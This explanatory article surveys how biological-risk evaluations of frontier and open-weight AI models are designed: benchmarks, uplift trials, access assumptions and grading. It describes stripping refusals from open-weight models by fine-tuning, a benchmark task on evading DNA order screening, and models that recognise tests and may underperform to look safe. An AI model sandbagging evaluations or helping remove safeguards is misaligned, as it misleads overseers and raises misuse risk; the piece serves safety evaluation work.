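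Three biologists with PhDs also spent about 22 hours talking to the two snapshots. They found that the models tended to stay at a conceptual level and withhold practical detail, but did not always refuse consistently. SecureBio thinks this probably makes the models less helpful to novices, but that experienced people could still use the high-level advice. It would not draw a conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 refuses compared with GPT-5.4. On BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that a model should either refuse or answer, only GPT-5.4's result reflected the effect of its filters.

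OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High capability in biology, so the gap in the ABLE results probably didn't affect that decision. The gap matters more for the Critical level, which concerns experts, because experts do protein design. Testing a snapshot without trained refusals would have been the obvious remedy, but OpenAI would have had to trust an outside group with it.

### GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and the vetted user

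Two months later OpenAI released a model with most of those refusals gone. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 3 June, describes the model as GPT-5.5 with further training for the life sciences. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Only approved organisations can use it. OpenAI vets them, reviews suspicious activity afterwards and can withdraw access, but it does not run automated monitors that block answers in real time.

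Users of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 can use nearly all of the model's capabilities. Running the ABLE tasks on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 might also help settle what GPT-5.5 could have done, although the extra training would inflate the result.

OpenAI ran six biological and chemical tests of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 working without a human partner. The model did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on all of them except virology troubleshooting, and it scored well below OpenAI's threshold for concern on DNA design. OpenAI concluded that the model's capability was High but not Critical. The system card describes the main safeguards, vetting and monitoring, but doesn't report a test of either.

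An evaluation of this release should assume that some access controls will fail. Suppose 5,000 people can use the model, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of being malicious or losing control of their account. The chance of at least one such case in a year is $1-0.9999^{5000}$, or 39%. These numbers are made up, but they show why careful vetting of each customer doesn't justify treating misuse as impossible.

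The three main failures call for different user profiles. An insider is a trained scientist with a laboratory and a plausible reason for asking almost anything, so their requests may look just like the work that OpenAI approved. Evaluators should represent this person with experts who work for months, and should not assume that monitoring will detect the misuse. Anyone, including a novice, could be using a stolen account, but the thief's behaviour is more likely to stand out and access may last only days. If vetting fails altogether, an organisation that misstated its purpose gains access, and it can draw on its own money, staff and facilities.

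The duration of access matters because OpenAI reviews misuse after the answer has reached the user. If reviewers have a 10% chance each week of catching a misused account, the account has a 43% chance of lasting eight weeks. If they have a 30% chance each week, the chance of lasting eight weeks falls to 6%. Users keep what they learned before losing access, so evaluators should measure how much someone could achieve before the likely cut-off.

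OpenAI requires its customers to limit access to authorised users, control insider risks and remove access for people who no longer need the model. How well these controls work will depend on the customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that small and medium-sized teams can apply to a related biodefence programme, alongside partners such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A small team is unlikely to have a national laboratory's security, so the access assumption should describe the least secure customer that OpenAI would approve.

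### How hard testers should try

How much capability users can elicit from a model depends on their access as well as their skill. According to Zhang, OpenAI's policy is to aim for the "high end of expected elicitation" by attackers, adjusted for the access they are expected to have. An API customer can attach software to the model, run it many times and, if the developer sells that service, train it further. Someone who downloads the model can do all of this without the developer's permission.

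Giving the model suitable tools is the easiest improvement. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse the web because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially improved results on biological tests. Testers should also fix trivial failures. SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 reason well about biology but lose marks for indenting a script wrongly, which a human user could correct in seconds. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, and the grading software treated clear answers as missing until Reflection AI removed the sign.

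More computing improves scores in some forms but not in others. When Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer the same question and took the most common answer, scores did not improve. But GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs with about ten times the computing budget, beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology and biothreat tests, even though GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had extra training in other parts of biology. Counting only the best of three attempts at each problem raised the score of Reflection AI's Beam model on one ABC-Bench task from an average of 27.9% to 51.6%. The higher score is a better guide to what an expert could get from the model than to what a novice could, because a novice may not recognise the best attempt.

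Further training costs more and can change the result more. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on OpenAI's test of practical laboratory questions, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. Leaving out further training is hard to justify when a model's weights can be downloaded.

### Models that anyone can download

Steph Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she says that the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". If safeguards are that easy to remove, a test of the released version measures only what the model gives users who leave them in place.

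OpenAI's work on gpt-oss in August 2025 is the best historical example of testing a modified model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch. They trained one version not to refuse, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero and preserved its general abilities. They trained another on biology as well.

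The biology-trained version of gpt-oss did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal tests and worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) divides the release decision into two questions: whether attackers could train the model up to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's safety advisers answered no to the first. On the second, the company found that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests.

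Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added, which would have worked against OpenAI. A more serious limitation today is that their ceiling depended on the training methods and data of 2025, and people who have the weights can keep trying with better ones.

Developers of open models published more biological tests in 2026, but not all of the ones that describe their methods in detail followed OpenAI's example. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of a coding model with public questions and private tests, some of them about workflows related to harmful agents. Meta concluded that open release was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. NVIDIA lists a VCT score of 37.0% for the later open model Muse Glimmer, against 48.0% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and *Muse Glimmer 30B*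 rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Zhang found that some other major open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely not said publicly which attackers they had in mind.

Reflection AI gives the fullest account. It compared Beam, which it released in November 2026, with 12 other open models. Beam came first on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test with 61%, only 0.3 points ahead of the next model. It tied for third on the text-only VCT and came eighth on the other two knowledge benchmarks. Beam refused 64.6% of the BioTIER prompts that a model should refuse, whereas ten of the other models refused 35.9% or less. Reflection AI concluded that Beam's marginal contribution to biological risk was immaterial.

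The biological part of the report describes no test of a Beam model with its refusals removed. This matters most for Reflection AI's small trial, in which 20 people without a science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a past pandemic virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user accounted for most of the difference. Even if the gap were real, it could come from Beam's stronger refusals, which someone could train away after downloading the model. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it could not measure whether either model gives novices material help, though Reflection AI concluded that neither does.

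Judging a release by its marginal risk is reasonable up to a point, because withholding a model prevents very little if attackers can already download an equally good one. But if each new model is allowed to beat the previous best by three points because three points seem immaterial, the best open model will be 30 points better after ten releases, and no developer will have had to call its own contribution large. OpenAI's first question guards against this because it compares the modified model with a fixed level of danger. Developers of open models should ask both questions, and remove the refusals from the new model and its rivals before comparing them.

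## Building computer-based tests that resemble laboratory work

Removing a model's refusals lets testers see what it can do, but the result still depends on the tasks they set. Test designers have moved from textbook questions to questions about failed experiments, and then to tasks where the model operates software. Each step brings the tests closer to laboratory work, but a model can still do well on nearly all these tests without anyone handling a sample.

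### Questions about failed experiments

A model may have read the answer to a textbook question. Troubleshooting questions are harder to answer from memory, because the model has to reason back from a bad result to its cause. OpenAI uses a private set of SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions in which several options may be right. Somebody can know a lot of virology and still score low in this format, which helps to explain the experts' 22% average on the VCT. Suppose a question has five statements to mark as true or false, and earns credit only if all five are marked correctly. Somebody who judges 74% of statements correctly would score $0.74^5$, or about 22%, and somebody who guesses would score about 3%.

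OpenAI made ProtocolQA Open-Ended by removing the answer options from 108 multiple-choice questions written by the research organisation FutureHouse, so that a model can't find the answer by elimination. Each question describes a common published protocol with a glaring error, reports what happened in the laboratory, and asks for a fix. This is more realistic than multiple choice, but a model that remembers the published protocol could find the error by comparing the two versions. Real mistakes are also often less obvious.

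OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to address both problems. Scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols they had personally used, including the equipment and reagents, and changed at least several steps if a protocol came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, introducing a subtle or realistic mistake and describing the resulting failure. After independent experts reviewed the questions, 52 protocols and 156 questions remained.

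Those 156 questions probably provide less information than 156 independent questions would, because a model that misunderstands a protocol may get all three questions about it wrong. If answers about the same protocol have a correlation of 0.5, the set is equivalent to $156/(1+2\times0.5)=78$ independent questions. The standard error on a score of 50% is then nearly six percentage points, rather than four, so a gain of three or four points between two models could easily be noise.

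These questions leave out much of what makes troubleshooting difficult. The writer has planted a known error and chosen which details to mention. In a real experiment, several things may have gone wrong at once, and nobody may have recorded the detail that matters. A scientist can also run a control experiment and use the result to reconsider the problem, but the model gets only one chance to answer.

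OpenAI describes some of its questions as tests of tacit knowledge, including a multiple-choice set written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. To answer the multiple-choice questions, a person would need to know people in the field or have tried the protocol. These questions test obscure facts rather than the physical skill that Ho and Berg meant by somatic tacit knowledge. A high score is evidence only that a model can pass on specialists' tips.

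### Tasks that the model carries out with software

SecureBio's ABC-Bench gives models tasks to complete instead of questions to answer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) argues that an agentic biosecurity test should use tasks from a plausible path to harm, give the model realistic tools, score the product objectively, include a precisely described human comparison, and be quick enough to repeat for every new model. The benchmark has three tasks: designing DNA fragments that fit together, getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot. Software checks the fragments or the code against fixed criteria and gives partial credit.

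Models did best where good documentation existed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 94% on fragment design and 100% on the robot task, but 78% on the screening task, which has no published method. Liu and colleagues infer that models apply established methods well and are weaker at inventing new ones. But all three tasks are largely coding problems, so a model that improved only at programming could appear to have improved at biology.

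The team's wet-lab check covered only the robot task. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for three runs with a commercial kit, and sequencing confirmed that all three assembled the DNA correctly. A human assistant told the model where the materials were and passed back error messages until the script ran. The success rate was higher than in the computer version, which the researchers attribute to the model not always checking its work in the simulator. So the computer test seems to have understated what the model could do with a little help. But the runs used a standard kit and the supplier's own test DNA, so they don't show that the model could manage a difficult assembly.

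*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan et al., 2026) tests whether a model can operate specialised biological AI tools in a protein-design project. It has one planning task and eight tasks for carrying out the plan, such as finding a protein's structure, choosing a tool, running it and selecting the best designs. Each model attempts each task ten times. If a task depends on an earlier one, the testers supply the correct earlier answer, so they can still measure performance on the later task when the model fails the earlier one.

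Cai and colleagues estimate the chance of completing the whole project by multiplying the eight success rates, counting only perfect scores as successes. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that succeeded at every task at least once. It had a perfect record on four of them, and its rates on the others were 30%, 30%, 50% and 60%. The product is

$$0.3\times0.3\times0.5\times0.6=0.027,$$

or about 2.7%. "Succeeded at every step" and "would succeed about once in 37 attempts" are both fair descriptions of the same result, and they leave very different impressions. The estimate itself is rough. It may be too high, because in a real project a wrong answer at one step would spoil the next, or too low, because an imperfect answer may be good enough and a user could step in.

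Giving a model tools doesn't guarantee it will use them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored highest on an ABLE task about identifying the important parts of a protein, but its transcripts show little or no tool use, and Cai and colleagues suspect it was reciting its training data. The same model came last on the two tasks that required the most work with software. Testers should therefore read transcripts before treating a score as evidence of skill with tools.

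Some newer tests use existing laboratory results as the answer key. In one OpenAI test, the model must identify which of five proteins binds to its target. All five score well in the usual prediction software, so the model can't succeed just by repeating the software's predictions. Guessing would score 20%, and OpenAI sets its level of concern at 50%, on the grounds that errors compound over a long project. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) includes only biological design tasks for which good laboratory measurements already exist. This bases the scores on real biology without new experiments, but it limits the test to what somebody has already measured, and some of the data may have been in the models' training sets.

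### Realistic scenarios and better-informed users

A biologist who asks a model for help has a goal but may not know which software would serve it. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models on choosing and operating such software. To test choosing, they wrote 32 questions about what particular tools do and 29 about which tool would suit a described project. They gave the models web access and asked each question in two forms, with 53 options and with none.

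Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the plain questions in multiple-choice form. On the scenario questions, many scores were between about 30% and 70%. Models refused the scenario questions more often because these involved some risk. Refusals don't explain the whole drop, though, since models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

The study can't quite establish that realism makes the task harder, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The scenario questions were different from the plain questions, rather than the same questions with context added, and may simply have been harder. Researchers could settle this with a paired design, writing each question both ways, giving both versions to the same model and comparing the answers. With only 29 scenarios, a score of 50% also has a standard error of about nine points, so small differences between models mean little.

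In the operating part, the models had to use two existing tools, one that predicts how viruses may evade immunity and one that redesigns proteins. Lee and colleagues wrote several versions of each prompt to imitate users with increasing knowledge of biology. The most basic version gave the goal and the minimum information. Later versions added advice on how to approach the task and then biological details. None gave much help with the code, because the assumed user understands some biology but has never used the tool.

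Adding knowledge to the prompt did not reliably improve performance. Telling the models the target length eliminated one of their most common errors in redesigning a harmless fluorescent protein. But for an influenza protein, performance fell as the prompts became more detailed. The models' usual mistake there was relying on one incomplete data file, and the researchers speculate that the extra details drew the models' attention to it.

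Expertise may still help somebody working with a model, because the prompts varied only what the user said at the start and gave the user no chance to correct later mistakes. Many failed attempts were sensible apart from a single mistake. Grok 4.3 often abandoned the protein task because the computer had no graphics processor, although it had been told in its instructions that none was needed. A user could have corrected this with one sentence. Lee and colleagues expect their results to underestimate the risk because users couldn't follow up. The test would imitate a skilled user better if a person, or a script based on the user profile, could respond to the model's mistakes.

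### Questions derived from a model of the threat

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) bases its prompts on what an attacker would have to do, whereas question writers tend to cover what biologists know best. It divides a bacterial attack into nine categories, divides those into smaller elements and tasks, and provides prompts to match. Several categories, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection, involve hardly any biology and rarely appear in other benchmarks.

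The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark has 1,010 prompts, each meant to be hard to answer with an ordinary web search because the information was missing or wrong, took hours to collect, or needed further analysis. The benchmark has no answer key, which makes it safer to share and harder for a model to memorise, but also means experts have to grade every response.

In the first run, 15 specialists in biology, biodefence and covert operations graded an unnamed open model. The model refused about 8% of the prompts, but the researchers had taken steps to reduce refusals, so ordinary users would see a different rate. On scales from 0 to 10, its responses averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger to the public. About 10% scored at least 6 on all three scales, and 1% scored at least 8. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk, and gave it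 an overall grade of B+ or A−, depending on how cautious the reader wants to be.

The scores are useful for seeing where a model's answers are accurate but too incomplete to act on. The overall grade is much less convincing because it adds up responses, whereas an attacker stuck at one point needs only the answer to that problem. The paper's figures for one of its three main measures also conflict. That measure counts a response as worrying if it is either dangerous or both accurate and complete. At the lower threshold, the paper reports 48% overall but between 76% and 94% in each of the nine categories, and an overall percentage can't be lower than all of its parts.

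The run also did not measure uplift directly. Uplift is inferred from the prompts being hard to answer by search alone, which would mean that a good response must add something. But nobody graded the model's responses alongside what people could find in an hour of searching, and search engines have changed since the researchers checked whether they could answer the prompts.

### Experts who answer for pay

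Developers often compare models with experts to help interpret the models' scores. The table shows average scores on the tasks that both experts and models attempted in the two SecureBio benchmarks. The last column excludes models that refused at least half of a task.

| Task | Experts | Experts' average | Best model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench: DNA fragment design | 12 | 33% | 96% |
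| ABC-Bench: order screening | 13 | 22% | 78% |
| ABC-Bench: robot code | 9 | 20% | 100% |
| ABLE: planning | 11 | 55% | 92% |
| ABLE: running a design tool | 11 | 86% | 86% |
| ABLE: choosing among designs | 11 | 70% | 92% |

These scores probably understate how well biologists with PhDs can design DNA fragments. The ABC-Bench experts had to solve each task by writing Python code, with a limit of five hours, and got $200 for each one they finished. Liu and colleagues point out that an expert would normally use dedicated design software or work by hand. The team corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation, but deeper programming errors still lowered the experts' scores. The experts also got no feedback between tasks that might have led them to spend less time on research and more on checking.

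SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* admits that it is hard to recreate the conditions in which a motivated person works. Someone who badly wants a result can spend weeks on it, ask colleagues and try again after failing. Testing people without these conditions can produce a weak human baseline. This doesn't change the model's own result, but it exaggerates the model's advantage over people and how much it would help someone who already has the skills being tested. Letting experts use their normal tools and basing part of their pay on results would probably bring the baseline closer to what a motivated person can do.

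Whether a model outperforms experts also depends on which experts the organisers recruit. In ABLE, the seven participants with hands-on experience of similar design tools averaged 94% on running the tool, while the four without it averaged 72%. The best model scored 86%. The scoring can also favour models. Experts had an hour to write a plan, and the rubric rewarded completeness, which suits models that can produce pages of detail in a minute.

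### Harmless substitutes

Testers often replace a dangerous organism or protein with a harmless one so they can publish the test and avoid creating hazardous information. Ackerman and colleagues doubt the testers' assumption that a model would do about as well on the real task. The public literature has less laboratory guidance on a controlled pathogen than on a common bacterium, but may have much more about its history as a weapon. A model trained on that literature could be worse or better at the dangerous version, and a test with the substitute wouldn't show which.

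The RAND study gives some support to this worry. The fluorescent protein was the easier case because all its data were in one place, while the data for the influenza protein were spread over two databases. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did well on the fluorescent protein, but they refused the influenza task or filters blocked it. A tester who used only the fluorescent protein would have overestimated what the released models would do with the influenza protein and missed an error that became common with messier data.

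ABLE avoids the problem by using a protein from a virus that infects humans and withholding the details from publication. As a result, outsiders can't fully check the test, and seven of the 15 models refused every task. Disguising a task's purpose may not prevent refusals. Liu and colleagues worded their screening task to hide its purpose, but several OpenAI and Anthropic models detected it and refused all or nearly all of the task.

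Testers could check a harmless substitute by giving models without trained refusals a small, private set of tasks in both harmless and dangerous versions. If scores on the harmless version predict scores on the dangerous one across several models, the harmless version is probably good enough for routine use. If they don't, a low score on the harmless version is weak evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability.

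### Automated graders

Experts can't read thousands of answers every time a developer updates a model, so most of these tests rely on automatic grading. Ordinary software can check whether a file is valid or a script runs. Grading plans and written explanations takes judgement, and testers increasingly use another language model for this. For long written questions about biological threats, OpenAI had o1-preview grade the answers, compared its grades with those of a trusted biosecurity expert, and revised the rubric and the grader in response. Agreement with one expert is a fairly weak check, because experts disagree. Ackerman and colleagues discarded any score that differed from the median for that response by more than a quarter of the scale.

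Lee and colleagues tested their graders more thoroughly. They altered transcripts so that each clearly passed or failed a criterion, had a biologist review them, and tried 14 models as judges. Panels of three did better than single judges, and the best panels were right on 69% to 94% of transcripts, depending on the task. When the team ran each judge on the chosen panels ten times and combined the judges' most common verdicts, accuracy was between 62.5% and 89%. The lowest figure is 10 correct out of 16, and random guessing would do at least that well 23% of the time. Consistent judges were not always accurate, since one gave the same verdicts in every run but was right only 62.5% of the time.

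Grading errors do more than add noise. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that truly deserve to pass, $s$ the share of good answers that the grader passes, and $t$ the share of bad answers that it fails. The reported pass rate is

$$\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-t).$$

If $s$ and $t$ are both 75%, a model that should score 20% scores 35%, and one that should score 80% scores 65%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 30. This is especially a problem for relative capability assessments, which depend on measuring that gap. Lee and colleagues sensibly used fixed rules for their main results and the model judges only for extra detail.

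Fixed rules also miss some failures. For the protein task, the rules checked that the model had run the tool and produced a valid sequence of the right length, but they did not check whether the protein would work. A model could therefore pass without producing anything useful for laboratory work.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that some models can tell, and that they are more likely to do so in agentic tasks than in chat. Their own tasks contained many clues. The protein task, for example, was described to the model as a demonstration. They list these clues as a limitation and say they don't know whether the clues raised or lowered the scores.

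How a developer should read a result depends on how the model's behaviour changes during tests. A model that holds back could get a low score and wrongly appear safe, which is the more dangerous mistake. A model that refuses more during tests would make the safeguards look better than they are. Suppose a model would score 60% if it always tried, but it recognises the test in 30% of runs and scores only 20% in those. Its average would be 48%, which would not look suspicious.

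Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal some cases where it recognizes a test, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down. A stronger check is to run the same task with and without obvious clues, such as an unnatural file layout or a special command for submitting answers. If the scores differ, recognition could be affecting the result. Removing every clue is probably unrealistic, because models that can recognize a deliberately disguised biology task may well recognize a disguised test.

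### Scores above every tested expert

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, the model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. Without Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent, it scored about 54% on the VCT, 60% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 68% on World-Class Biology, which covers facts that only a handful of specialists know.

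The VCT score is about two points above GPT-5.5's 52%. If both models answered all 322 questions, the standard error on each score is nearly three points, so the difference could be noise. The gain on World-Class Biology looks real, but its size is unclear. SecureBio reports a gain of about nine points, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored 59%, but its earlier assessment gave that model 53.2%. A different set-up may explain the discrepancy.

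On agentic tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on every ABLE task it did not refuse, but it refused the highest-level planning. On ReproBAIT, which tests whether a model can rebuild a biological AI tool from the paper describing it, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered an average of 82% of the original tools' published performance. The version intended for release refused the order-screening task, but a version without trained refusals set a record on it, using a method that SecureBio considers inconvenient in practice.

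A score above every tested expert shows that the model can answer this kind of question at least as well as they can. How much this implies about experts in general depends on how many took the test. If a model beats all $n$ experts in a random sample, then at 95% confidence, at most $1-0.05^{1/n}$ of all such experts could still be better. That limit is 28% for the nine people who took the ABC-Bench robot task, and would be 8% for 36 people. The samples weren't random, so these figures are optimistic.

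GPT-5.6 Sol also isn't reliable just because it beats the experts. Its score of 54% means it still gets nearly half of the VCT wrong. Experts who score lower could be more useful in a laboratory if they know when they are unsure and can test their ideas at the bench.

SecureBio combines several of its benchmarks into a Bio Capabilities Index. Scores have risen steadily over successive generations of models, although some newer models score below their predecessors because they refuse more. The index is useful for tracking the trend, but it doesn't measure whether the new ability would matter to a particular user. SecureBio's specialists came closer to assessing this when they worked with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals. They found that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

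## Testing people with and without a model on written and computer tasks

SecureBio's specialists found GPT-5.6 Sol helpful, but they could not tell how well they would have done without it. An uplift trial adds a comparison group that works without the model. The quickest trials use written or computer tasks, which don't require a laboratory.

### Setting up a trial

Organisers should begin by drafting the sentence that will state their result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that adapts standards from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, offers a template. The template covers the people and their task, the AI access they had, what the comparison group had, the outcome and how much it changed (with a confidence interval), how long the study lasted, and where the result may not apply. A claim like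 "Claude helps novices with virology" omits most of these details. Organisers can fill in everything except the size of the change before they recruit anyone.

The user profile determines how much biology the recruits should know. Organisers should also ask about experience with AI, which can vary a lot among people who know equally little biology. They then randomly assign people to work with or without a model, or have each person alternate between the two from task to task. Alternating stops a few unusually able people from distorting the comparison, though someone may use what a model taught them on a task they are meant to do without one. Because teammates share answers, organisers should assign each team to one group and count it as one observation.

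An "internet only" group has become harder to arrange because search engines now show answers written by AI. Participants in this group may also secretly use a chatbot, which makes the model's effect look smaller. Organisers must also decide which baseline the group represents. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, which captures everything AI has added since then but doesn't isolate what one release adds. If people score 10% with a search engine, 40% with last year's model and 45% with the new one, the new model's uplift is 35 points over the search engine and 5 points over last year's model. A developer needs both figures to judge how much help people would have after the release and how much of it is due to the release.

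Organisers need to state which version of the model participants use, and preferably keep it the same throughout. They also have to choose whether it refuses risky questions. In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published in January 2024, half of 50 biologists with PhDs and half of 50 students used the model to answer questions about biological threats. The biologists got a research version that answered risky questions directly, and the students got the ordinary one. The model raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Even if the gains were real, it would be unclear whether the biologists benefited more because they knew more or because their version didn't refuse. A RAND study from the same month, in which small teams planned attacks with or without a language model, found no significant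 difference in how viable the plans were. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

People also need practice with the model, or the trial may mostly measure how badly beginners use it. How much they need depends on the kind of user the trial represents. A short introduction is enough for a casual user, but a determined one would spend weeks learning. When testing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic put an experienced user of language models on each team, alongside a biologist and an operational expert.

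Paying participants a bonus for correct answers would make them try harder, but it would also give the comparison group a reason to cheat. The best compromise is probably to pay the bonus and supervise everyone's computer use.

Finally, graders score the work against a rubric without knowing who had a model. Removing names may not be enough to hide this. In the study described next, people with models wrote longer answers with more step-by-step lists, so a grader could often guess who had one. Organisers can reduce this problem by making everyone fill in the same form, with a word limit for each part.

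### A trial with eight sets of tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 biology novices. (This is Chen Bo Calvin Zhang of Scale AI, not the Zhang who devised the user profiles.) Ten of them, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program, and most did one long computer task under just one of these conditions. The researchers paid the first group $28 an hour and the second $50, without bonuses.

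People in the model group could switch among several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. People in the other group had to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid its AI summaries. The researchers logged all use of the models on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere.

Six of the eight task sets consisted of questions: the VCT, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, World-Class Biology, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The other two were ABC-Bench and a long virology design task. Participants had an hour and a half for most questions, up to six hours for the harder ones, and up to 13 hours for the virology task. Every 30 minutes they submitted their best guess and their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran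 out or when they had made no real progress since the last guess.

Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them.

These figures don't quite match, since 17 divided by 5 is 3.4. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, which is how the paper labels the interval. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are $0.05/0.95=0.053$. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of $0.219/1.219$, or 18%. "About three and a half times as accurate" would be a better description.

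The adjusted rates are also lower than the raw averages. Novices with models averaged more than 25% on at least seven of the tasks or task sets. The difference may arise because the adjusted rates describe a typical person on a typical question, so a few easy questions would raise the raw average without changing the adjusted rate much.

### A ratio or a difference

The result sounds alarming when reported as novices being three and a half times as accurate with models, but modest when reported as a gain of 12 percentage points. Novices with models still got about 83% of answers wrong, compared with 95% without them. The choice of measure also affects which tasks seem most worrying, as the raw averages show.

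| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| ABC-Bench: DNA fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

The VCT has the highest ratio but the smallest gain of the three. With a model, the share of novices who could do fragment design rose from a minority to a majority.

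Estimating extra harm requires the difference between the rates with and without the model, which can't be calculated from their ratio unless the starting rate is known. Increases from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but the first is 0.3 percentage points and the second is 60.

Ratios become important when a project has several steps. If someone needs three correct answers in a row and each is independent, the chance of getting all three rises from $0.05^3$, about 0.01%, to $0.17^3$, about 0.5%. That is a 39-fold increase, but a gain of less than half a percentage point. The large ratio is a reason to keep watching the trend, since another improvement of the same size would matter much more, but it isn't evidence that novices can already do the project. Reports should give both starting and final rates so that readers can calculate the ratio and the gain.

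### How far the result can be trusted

The ten people in the first cohort gave all the answers in six of the eight sets. Because they alternated between working with and without a model, the comparison between their own scores is fairly reliable, but ten people are a small sample for claims about novices in general. The computer tasks had about 15 participants each, split between the two conditions. Some participants had evaluated models or written prompts professionally, so they may have used the models better than most novices would.

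Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with models outscored experts without them on three of the four sets where they could compare the two groups. On the VCT, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had an hour and a half.

The task closest to what an attacker would have to do, a multi-step design of a new biological agent, gave the least clear result. Models didn't help, but the organisers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they think this hid much of the benefit because nobody had to find the paper. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which affected three of the ten grading criteria for the last part of the task, so human and model scores on that part aren't directly comparable.

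The study's conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce misuse has a related weakness. It is based on the finding that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, but the blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger refusals. The study's own data support the objection, since two of the four models tested alone on the virology design task refused most or all of it.

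### When the model does better alone

Models working alone often outscored novices using them. Models alone scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, compared with 25.3% for assisted novices, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2%. This is surprising, because a novice could paste in the question and copy the answer.

Part of the gap may come from participants using weaker models than the best one tested alone. Many also second-guessed the models. About 83% tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. If a model is right 49% of the time, and a user keeps half of its correct answers and fixes none of its wrong ones, the user scores about 25%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

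On Humanity's Last Exam, however, assisted novices averaged 27.8%, above the best model's 21.1%. This exception is weak evidence that novices improve on a model's work, because the models had one attempt, while participants had up to four hours and a few found questions from the test posted online.

The right score for a risk assessment depends on the user. The assisted score is the better estimate of what an ordinary novice can do today, if the trial used the current model. The model's own score is more relevant for someone who just follows its advice or lets it carry out the task as an agent. It is also a reasonable forecast for novices in general, because people get better at using models and the models need less guidance. Developers should use the higher of the two scores when deciding whether a model meets a capability threshold, because that decision has to hold for months after release.

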